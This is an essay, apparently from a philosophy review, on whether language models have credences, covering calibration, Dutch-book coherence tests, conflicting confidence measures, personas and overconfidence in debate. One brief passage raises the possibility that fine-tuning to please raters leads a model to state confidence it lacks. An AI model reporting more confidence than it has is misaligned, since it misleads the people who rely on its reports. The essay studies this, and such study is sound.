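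Smolin and Wilder use the true outcomes to check whether a decision carries information about the outcome that *z* leaves out, as it would if a model screened the right patients for reasons that its inferred confidence didn't reflect. For the strongest models, they found very little such information. They don't compare *z* with how often the event happened, so they have not found models that are both badly calibrated and predictable. But a badly calibrated model could pass their test of whether confidence guides choices.

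A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold could also pass the kidney test. An interpretationist might reply that a strong model does the same in three unrelated domains, using rules written in ordinary language, and that this is much closer to what we expect of a believer. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

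It is also unclear whose belief *z* would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So part of a model's confidence is common to all its conversations, and part forms within a single one. Similarly, a person may have no opinion about two German cities until somebody asks.

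### Betting against a model

The other mark of credence is coherence. Researchers can test it by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a sure profit from incoherent probabilities. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books and reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise some sentences as equivalent.

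Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could make by betting against models' probabilities. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events built from these ranges, such as "in the second or third range", and asked each question in a separate session.

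Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event *i*, and $M_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it, and may stake one dollar in total. She chooses the stakes that make her worst result as good as possible:

$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\text{outcomes}}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_i-p_i)$$

In one case, a model gave 40% to the second range, 38.33% to the third and 81.67% to the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. The bettor stakes a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and a third against their combination. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and she gains a third of the 3.34-point difference, or 1.1 cents. This also means that at least one of the model's answers would have to change by 1.1 percentage points or more to make them coherent.

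Someone betting against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, could make a sure profit of 0.2 cents per dollar on average, compared with 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence and accuracy rankings.

Random error can't explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical on all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking made the answers less coherent. Mentioning that she had had coffee had some effect, and saying that her gut feeling was about 70% had a much larger one. But the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities together. The model may have had a consistent view that didn't show when the questions were asked separately, or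 it may have had no settled view and made the numbers add up only when they were requested together. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats incoherence as all or nothing. It records only whether a Dutch book exists, since a bettor can make any sure profit as large as she likes by raising her stakes. That is reasonable for testing whether probabilities obey the rules exactly. But the degree of incoherence matters when deciding whether someone or something has credences, because hardly anyone would pass an exact test.

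### When a violation belongs to the measure

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration alone can't show that confidence is coherent. Among other rules, they tested whether a model is at least as confident on a logically easier question. To answer "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?", a model has to identify the director and then recall his birthplace. If the question names David Fincher, it only has to recall the birthplace. When they measured a Qwen model's confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, the model was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time.

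The figure was only 4.9% when confidence was read from the model's output. But those readings were nearly always close to certainty, and numbers that hardly vary can't often be in the wrong order, so the low figure isn't evidence of better coherence. Sampled agreement was also much better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation can occur either because the model's credences are incoherent or because the spread of its sampled answers doesn't match its credences. They argue that either cause makes the numbers unsuitable for decisions that need coherent probabilities. An engineer may not need to know which cause is responsible, but only the first would count against the model's credences.

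The sampling temperature could produce such a mismatch. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which sharpens a model's probabilities and can change which of two questions the model is more confident about. A model that obeys the rule at a temperature of 1 could therefore break it at 0.5.

Sixteen samples also leave a lot to chance. A model that gives its favoured answer 80% of the time on both questions obeys the rule, but in two sets of 16 samples, the full question will show more agreement than the easier one about 41% of the time, which looks like a violation. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise doesn't explain the violations, because some grew when they took more samples. Those violations, however, were changes in confidence when they reworded a question, which is a different test.

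A more basic problem is that even a perfectly coherent person could break the rule as the test applies it. Suppose she is 90% sure that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club* and certain that Coppola was born in New York. She will be at least 90% confident in her answer to the full question. If she is then asked the easier question, where David Fincher was born, and is only 30% confident in her best guess, her confidence falls by at least 60 points. Her credences are still coherent, although she is wrong about who directed the film. Anyone who knows the correct answer by both steps must also know the second step, but the test uses the answer the model favours even if it is wrong. Some of the 31% may therefore come from confident mistakes about the first step.

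*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows how much a model's apparent confidence can depend on how researchers measure it. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When the researchers read them from the tokens "yes" and "no", the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" on both questions. When they asked the model to state its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122 and the sum tended to be too high. Since the two methods tended to err in opposite directions, at most one of them can match the model's credences exactly.

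### Where the studies disagree

Smolin and Wilder call the strongest models highly coherent, while Andrews and Sarkar find incoherence in every family of models they tested. These results are compatible because the two studies test different kinds of agreement. Smolin and Wilder check whether many responses about one event fit a single probability, but they never ask about the opposite event or about combinations of events. A model could give 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, act on each number exactly as instructed, and do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test while losing money to Andrews and Sarkar's bettor.

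A language model's calibration and coherence can improve together, but they don't always. Matta and colleagues say that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, and some of their results support this. A version of a Llama model trained on human preferences was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its confidence in two-step questions was 15% less consistent with its confidence in the separate steps. However, asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its inconsistency on two-step questions by 41%. Only its sensitivity to wording stayed about the same.

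Andrews and Sarkar's correlation of 0.91 supports the same conclusion, but it comes from comparing different models and uses accuracy, which depends on more than calibration. A more capable model may be better at both. Li and colleagues give a clearer reason to expect some overlap between incoherence and miscalibration. They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the average probability of a label should have been one third. Jev's average was 38%, and the extra 4.7 points made its probabilities both incoherent, since they added up to an average of 1.14 per text, and too high compared with the facts.

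The studies also seem to disagree about stated confidence, which Smolin and Wilder found highly informative and Matta and colleagues found nearly useless. But they used different models and asked different questions. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before giving a probability for an outside event. Matta and colleagues had a model answer first, then asked it how likely its answer was to be right and told it to reply with only a number.

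### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues take seriously the objection that coherence is the wrong standard for a language model. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while a model learns from text by millions of people who contradict one another. A base model that gives high probability to both a claim and its denial may therefore be doing what it was trained to do.

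Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on whether the model's states aim at truth. Someone who falsely believes she is the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but someone who only imagines it has made no mistake. They conclude that a base model generally has no beliefs, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it, because its states succeed if they help predict text, true or not. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful replies can make these states aim at truth. They may then be beliefs, which ought to be coherent.

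Hofweber and colleagues support this with an argument about accuracy from the philosopher James Joyce. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial, its total penalty under the Brier rule is higher than it would be with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, whether the claim is true or false.

| | Credences 0.7 and 0.5 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
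| Claim is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, even if no one offers it a bet.

On this view, base models, which are often well calibrated, would have no beliefs, while fine-tuned models, which are often overconfident, could have them. Whether fine-tuned models do have beliefs depends on what fine-tuning rewards. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true. Raters also like confident answers, so fine-tuning a model to please them selects for truth only indirectly.

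Even where the coherence norm applies, Hofweber and colleagues don't require a model to meet it in order to have credences. They base a model's credence in a claim on its probability of assenting to it, which doesn't guarantee that its credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1. If they don't, the model has incoherent credences, as a person might. It is also hard to fault a fine-tuned model for this incoherence, because it may still be reproducing contradictions from its original training text. To tell whether the incoherence comes from the model or from that text, researchers would have to train a model on text whose consistency they control.

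### Incoherence compared with miscalibration

People's probability judgments are incoherent as well as miscalibrated, so neither defect rules out having credences. But large incoherence is more serious than miscalibration because it can leave us unable to say how high a credence is. The student with the prankster's atlas is wrong about geography, yet we know how sure she is. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 11% to a statement that a label applied and 42% to a statement that it didn't. The first answer implies a credence of 0.11 that the label applies, and the second implies 0.58. The model's choices might settle which number is its credence, though facts about the texts and labels couldn't. If it bet as though the probability were 0.11 however we worded the bet, we would have more reason to take 0.11 as its credence. If its bets changed with the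 wording, it would have no single credence about the label. None of these studies combines the tests of coherence and choice in this way.

The amount of incoherence also matters, and we can roughly judge it by comparison with people's. If we treat the two groups' averages as one person's opinions, the 15-point excess in the estimates of the separate natural causes of death would lose that person about 3.75 cents per dollar to Andrews and Sarkar's bettor. GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.2 cents per dollar, and Mistral Small 3.2 lost 20. The comparison is loose because averaging hides some of the inconsistency in individual people's answers, and a longer list of questions gives a bettor more chances. Still, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on simple questions about stocks is too small to be much reason to deny it credences. Mistral Small 3.2's is large enough to cast doubt on whether its answers express any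 definite credences about those stocks, though the incoherence could also come from asking about each event separately.

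## Whether the argument carries over from people to fine-tuned language models

Some researchers infer from a model's overconfidence that it has no real confidence at all, which is the inference the human evidence is meant to block. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, conclude that current models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". Their reasons are that the models overstate their confidence and that whether a model sticks to an answer depends on how someone asks it to reconsider.

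One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 on 187 questions about causes, 250 about whether an argument is valid and 46 statistical puzzles. The researchers asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they asked it to think again and recorded whether it kept its answer, assuming that a confident model would. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave all their answers about arguments a score of 100, although the three models got only 62% to 70% of the questions about causes and arguments right. When told to think again about the arguments, GPT-4-turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones.

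The wording of the request made a large difference on the questions about causes. One version was just "Please think again carefully". Another, given after the model had stated its confidence, included an explanation that the researchers always ask for a double check.

| Model | Answers kept after the plain request | Answers kept after the explained request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 65% |
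| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

A model's overconfidence doesn't show that it lacks credences. People who say they are certain are wrong about one time in five, and we don't conclude that they have no sense of confidence. Overconfidence is also poor evidence of incoherence, since someone who gives rain a 90% chance every day in a dry place can still be coherent.

People's probability judgments also change with wording, as in the 15-point gap between estimates for natural causes of death, but Mistral's jump from 13% to 98% is much larger. The human case therefore doesn't undermine the inference from the effect of wording. If Mistral's confidence in its answers determined whether it kept them, a polite explanation shouldn't have mattered so much.

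But a request to think again can itself be evidence. Suppose a student is 80% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and her teacher says "think again" after 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Once the teacher says it, the probability that the student was right falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.9}\approx47\%$$

and she should switch. If the teacher explains that she says this to everyone, the student should stay at 80%. Her credence in her first answer was the same in both cases, so whether she keeps the answer is a poor measure of it.

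This could explain why the wording matters, but not why GPT-4-turbo gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. A student who used her confidence well would keep the answers she was surest of. Pawitan and Holmes found that the models did this to some extent, as they were more likely to keep answers with higher token probabilities. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when its confidence score was at least 95, and 60% of the time otherwise. So these models' confidence was unstable but somewhat related to their accuracy. Pawitan and Holmes add that later models may not have the same weaknesses, and the newer, stronger models that Smolin and Wilder studied made decisions that fitted their stated probabilities.

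### What researchers attribute to models

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mostly mean it literally when they call a model confident, so the dispute can't be avoided by treating such talk as a figure of speech. They deny that "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for a token probability, because researchers describe models as confident about who directed a film as well as about which word comes next. They also deny that the number is just a useful signal that engineers have learned to extract. Many of these researchers say they want honest models, which report their own confidence accurately, and a model can't be honest about a confidence it doesn't have. So if models have no credences, the researchers' claims are false and not just loosely worded.

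Keeling and Street also distinguish two senses of "credence". In one, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. In the other, which many economists use, it is a summary of an agent's choices. They think researchers must mean mental states, because the researchers' evidence consists of reports and repeated answers, not patterns of choice. Smolin and Wilder have since studied models' choices, though a sceptic can still doubt that a mental state lies behind them.

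Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They consider a model that moves around a simulated space by typing commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain how it does this, but so might statistical patterns in text. Finding information about truth inside a model is not enough either. If a model's desires happened to be stronger for true claims than for false ones, researchers could use those desires to predict which claims were true without having found any beliefs.

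Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may miss them. A researcher can't simply read the probability of "Yes" as a credence, because it is the probability of a word, not of a proposition. Adding the probabilities of every other way of agreeing would still leave the problem of words that themselves express a degree of confidence. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, the 12% is the chance that it will pick the word "probably", while the word itself describes how likely the claim is. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine these two kinds of likelihood.

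How often a model's sampled answers agree depends on temperature and on other settings the user controls. For example, a user can restrict each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time and looks nearly certain, whatever its credence.

If the measurements don't track a model's credences, poor calibration doesn't show that those credences are badly calibrated, let alone that the model has none, and good calibration would be equally weak evidence that it has them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a continuing debate about whether anyone can reliably detect beliefs in a model.

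### How much poor calibration counts against a model

Poor calibration can still count against a model to some degree, and where that leaves an observer depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of systems with credences are well calibrated and 30% of systems without them are. Then 40% of systems with credences are poorly calibrated, and 70% of those without. An observer who thinks it equally likely that a model has credences or lacks them, and then learns that it is poorly calibrated, should lower the probability that it has them to

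$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.7}\approx36\%$$

Now suppose the observer is already 99.9% sure that a system has credences, as most of us are about other people. The same finding gives

$$\frac{0.999\times0.4}{0.999\times0.4+0.001\times0.7}\approx99.8\%$$

So a critic who counts overconfidence against a model but not against people isn't necessarily applying a double standard. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the critic had far more reason beforehand to believe that people have credences than that models do.

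But the critic has to use realistic numbers. If human overconfidence is typical, so that 65% of systems with credences are poorly calibrated instead of 40%, and the figure for systems without credences stays at 70%, the probability that the model has credences falls only from 50% to 48%.

It is less clear how far evidence from people can settle that share. People all have much the same kind of brain, so millions of overconfident people don't count as millions of independent cases. If human overconfidence comes from something peculiar to that brain, such as a limited memory for ways of being wrong, very different systems might have credences and be far better calibrated. The critic could then keep the figure for models nearer 40%.

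Even without the comparison to people, we would have reason to discount poor calibration in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model overconfident whether or not it has credences. If 90% of fine-tuned systems with credences and 95% of those without ended up overconfident, we would learn very little about whether a system had credences from finding that it was overconfident. Good calibration in base models is weak evidence for credences for the same reason, since training on next-word prediction tends to produce it either way.

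### Independent support for people's credences

One overconfident person with credences is enough to refute the claim that credence requires good calibration, so no difference between people and models can restore it. Such a difference can matter only as separate evidence about whether models have credences.

The most obvious difference is that we have many reasons to think people have credences besides what they report in quizzes. How sure people are explains where they look for their keys and when they buy insurance. We also know from experience what it is like to be unsure. Even rats wait longer for water when their choice is more likely to be right, which suggests that graded confidence doesn't depend on language.

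A model's statements of confidence are much weaker evidence of credence than a person's. Developers train models to reproduce human text, in which people often say how sure they are, so a model would learn to write "I'm 75% sure" whether or not it had a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street don't count such reports as evidence for this reason, though they allow that the reports might count under the right conditions.

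Others think this demands too much. Millière and Buckner describe a view defended by Cappelen and Dever, who start from our ordinary practice of saying that a model answered a question. We say the same of people without looking inside their heads, and answering a question normally involves having beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever argue that if we are justified in saying that a model answered, we are also justified in crediting it with beliefs. A critic can reply that someone who doubts that models have beliefs will also doubt that they answer questions in that sense.

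We have more support for attributing credences to people than to fine-tuned language models, but this doesn't weaken the argument from human overconfidence. The argument uses people as a counterexample to the claim that credence requires good calibration, so we must be sure that people have credences. It doesn't claim that models have the same support.

### Measurements that disagree

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 medical questions. Stated confidence was above 80% for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong, with medians between 90% and 100%. Token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong,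 it had often spread its probability over several options.

A single model's stated confidence can vary as much. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 hard factual questions in three ways, and it got about a third right.

| What GPT-4o had to do | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer each question and state its confidence | 87% | 31% |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate how many were right | 78% | 36% |
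| Estimate how many of ten it could answer, without answering | 25% | 36% |

GPT-4o looks extremely overconfident from the top row alone and underconfident from the bottom row alone. On an easier set of questions, all three methods gave confidence levels between 75% and 78%, close to its accuracy of 74%.

Different measures of a person's confidence can disagree too. The Konstanz students gave their general-knowledge answers an average confidence of 67%, but thought they had got only half of them right. So disagreement doesn't rule out credences, though GPT-4o's gap of 62 points is much larger than the students' 17. A model could have a fairly definite credence that some methods measure badly, or it could have none and produce a number that depends on how it is asked.

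We can often settle the matter with people by offering bets, but this is harder with some models. When Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its answers to the questions about causes, it offered even odds 55% of the time, which would mean it thought those answers were as likely to be wrong as right. With a shorter version of the request, it offered even odds 81% of the time, and then kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that it misunderstood betting odds. If so, we can't infer its confidence from the odds it offered, just as we couldn't infer a person's confidence from her odds if she didn't know what odds were.

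*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that stated confidence is the true test of a model's metacognition (its ability to judge its own performance), because an outside observer has to infer uncertainty from token probabilities. That may be right about metacognition, but having a credence doesn't require being able to report it. Rats have credences they can't report, and people whose choices reveal less confidence than they claim still have the credences they act on.

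### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning might make a model sound surer without changing how sure it is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives this as one of two possible explanations for confident errors. A model might in some sense "know" that its answer is wrong but answer confidently because its training rewarded pleasing people, or it might not recognise the error.

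If fine-tuning changes only what the model says, an overconfident model is like someone who says "90%" but will pay no more than 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they're right. We would then have no reason to think that the model's credences were badly calibrated. But anyone who defends models this way can't also use their stated confidence as evidence that they have credences.

Models sometimes reason to one number and report another. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), models explained their confidence in private notes before reporting a figure. When the notes contained a number, the reported figure did not match it in 9% of cases in debates between different models, and in 20% of cases in debates between copies of one model that could see each other's figures. The mismatch doesn't show which number was closer to a credence, because the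 model generated both.

To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers have to look inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe how to do this in a simpler case, where the model has to track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers train a small network to read the subject's number from the model's internal activity. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they check whether its internal state represented the subject as plural. If it did, they alter that state and see whether the verb becomes singular. If the verb changes, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake.

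Researchers could study confidence in a similar way, by looking for an internal state that tracks how likely an answer is to be right, both before and after fine-tuning, and changing it to see whether the model's stated confidence, hedging and decisions also change. If the state survived fine-tuning and still guided the model's decisions but not its stated confidence, the problem would be in how the model reports its confidence. If the state had become too extreme, the overconfidence would be in the state as well as in what the model says.

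This kind of test allows a representation to be wrong, and Millière and Buckner explain why it must. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. To represent flies, the state must be able to occur by mistake. So a model's internal state can be a representation even if it is sometimes wrong. For the same reason, a state can be a degree of confidence even if it is too high, although a state can also be wrong without being a credence.

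Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it keeps the states that lead to factually accurate replies. If that is right, the same training could make a model's states more like beliefs while making its confidence less well calibrated.

### Assigned personas

A model's confidence can also depend on whom it is told to imitate. Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate how many they would get right. All three models gave higher estimates as an expert and lower ones as a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed.

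Xu and colleagues then varied the persona's race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores with all of these personas, and by more for women than for men, while GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The findings about particular groups need some caution, because the paper's introduction describes an Asian persona as more confident than personas of other races, but its conclusion lists the Asian persona among those that made models underconfident.

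If a person's confidence rose whenever someone called her an expert, we might doubt that it measured her view of her answers. A similar change in a model with an assigned persona doesn't necessarily justify the same doubt, because the model may be estimating how well the persona would do. A chemist playing a layman on stage could say "I'd get three out of ten" while still believing she could get nine, because her line reflects what she thinks about laymen.

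This comparison works only partly, because an actor who played a layman well would also get seven of the questions wrong. The models gave a layman's modest estimates without making his mistakes, so the estimates fitted neither the character nor the models' own performance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that separate processes produce a model's answers and its confidence. If so, the stated confidence is a poor guide to whatever credence lies behind the answer.

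We can ask the chemist what she really thinks once she leaves the stage. But when a user removes the persona from a model's instructions, the model goes back to being the helpful assistant that fine-tuning produced, which may be another character. If so, one could say that each character has its own credences, or that none of these credences belong to the model. Or we could look for what stays the same across characters. Accuracy did, which suggests that the model's knowledge of science doesn't depend on the persona, even though its stated confidence does.

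### Adjusting after poor performance

People often correct their expectations after doing a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. In one of its five studies, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people predicted the results of American football games over ten weeks.

| | Share right | Share they expected to get right | Average gap |
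|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column measures the size of the gap between expected and actual accuracy, regardless of direction, for each person or for each week of a chatbot's predictions. Much of this gap is luck, because with about 14 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by around 10 points on average. ChatGPT therefore did about as well as anyone could. Each chatbot made only nine or ten sets of predictions, but there is no sign here that models are worse calibrated than people.

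People and chatbots differed when they estimated their scores afterwards. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash gives the example of people who expect to get 18 questions right, get 15, and then estimate 16. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes the most striking contrast, from a game of guessing what drawings show. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

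According to the university, only the people adjusted. The paper's abstract is more cautious, saying that models "often" fail to adjust, especially ChatGPT and Gemini. This matters because a failure that some models avoid is unlikely to be a feature of all language models.

Failing to adjust could be more serious than poor calibration, because responsiveness to evidence is a more plausible condition for having credences. But nobody had told Gemini its score. Cash and colleagues explain that people judge their performance partly by how the task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots probably have no such feelings. On this account, Gemini lacked some of the evidence available to people. A person who couldn't tell whether she was struggling might also fail to adjust, but she would still have credences.

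This doesn't explain why Gemini's estimate rose. With no new evidence, it should have stayed near 10. Perhaps Gemini treated having produced 20 answers as a sign of success. Its final estimate was about 67 percentage points too high, roughly as far off as the doctors' highest estimates of pneumonia risk. An error of that size doesn't rule out credences in either doctors or Gemini.

The error also concerned Gemini's own performance, and someone can respond well to evidence about football or medicine and still be a poor judge of her own test scores. Models do adjust when developers train them on their results. Steyvers and colleagues' model became much better calibrated after such training, much as people did after feedback in the laboratory. But people learned during the session, while the model learned because the researchers changed its weights. We would learn more by giving a model its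 score during a conversation and seeing whether its next estimate fell.

### Opposition in debate

A debate gives a model new evidence during the conversation. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 three-round debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. The researchers then had models debate copies of themselves.

| Debate | Confidence after the first speech | Confidence after the last speech |
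|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence that they had won. Only one side can win, but both can be that confident without either being incoherent, so this is not the logical impossibility Prasad and Nguyen call it. It does show that the model debaters are overconfident on average, as people are. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although the students' estimates varied far more than the models' did.

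The rise in confidence is harder to excuse. Prasad and Nguyen argue that hearing the other side should make a debater less sure. That isn't always true, since a weak reply from an opponent is good news. But a coherent debater can't expect to become more confident on average, because her present confidence must equal the average of what she expects it to be after the next speech:

$$P(\text{win})=E\left[P(\text{win}\mid\text{next speech})\right]$$

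Suppose a debater is 73% confident and thinks a weak reply is as likely as a strong one. If a weak reply would raise her confidence to 83%, a strong one must lower it to 63%. An unexpectedly poor opponent could still raise her confidence, but both sides can't have good reason to become more confident. When the models on both sides do, even when debating identical copies of themselves, they are giving too much weight to their own arguments or too little to their opponents'.

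People may do this too. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test human debaters, and the college figure is a single average, so we can't tell whether people's confidence would have risen less. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider why their opponent could win, confidence rose only from 67% to 70%. This resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding that people become less overconfident when they list reasons against their answers.

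Confidence can be biased and still respond to evidence. To show that the models' confidence did not depend on the arguments, researchers would have to find that it rose as much after strong replies as after weak ones. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check this because they had no reliable record of who had argued better. The models they used as judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.
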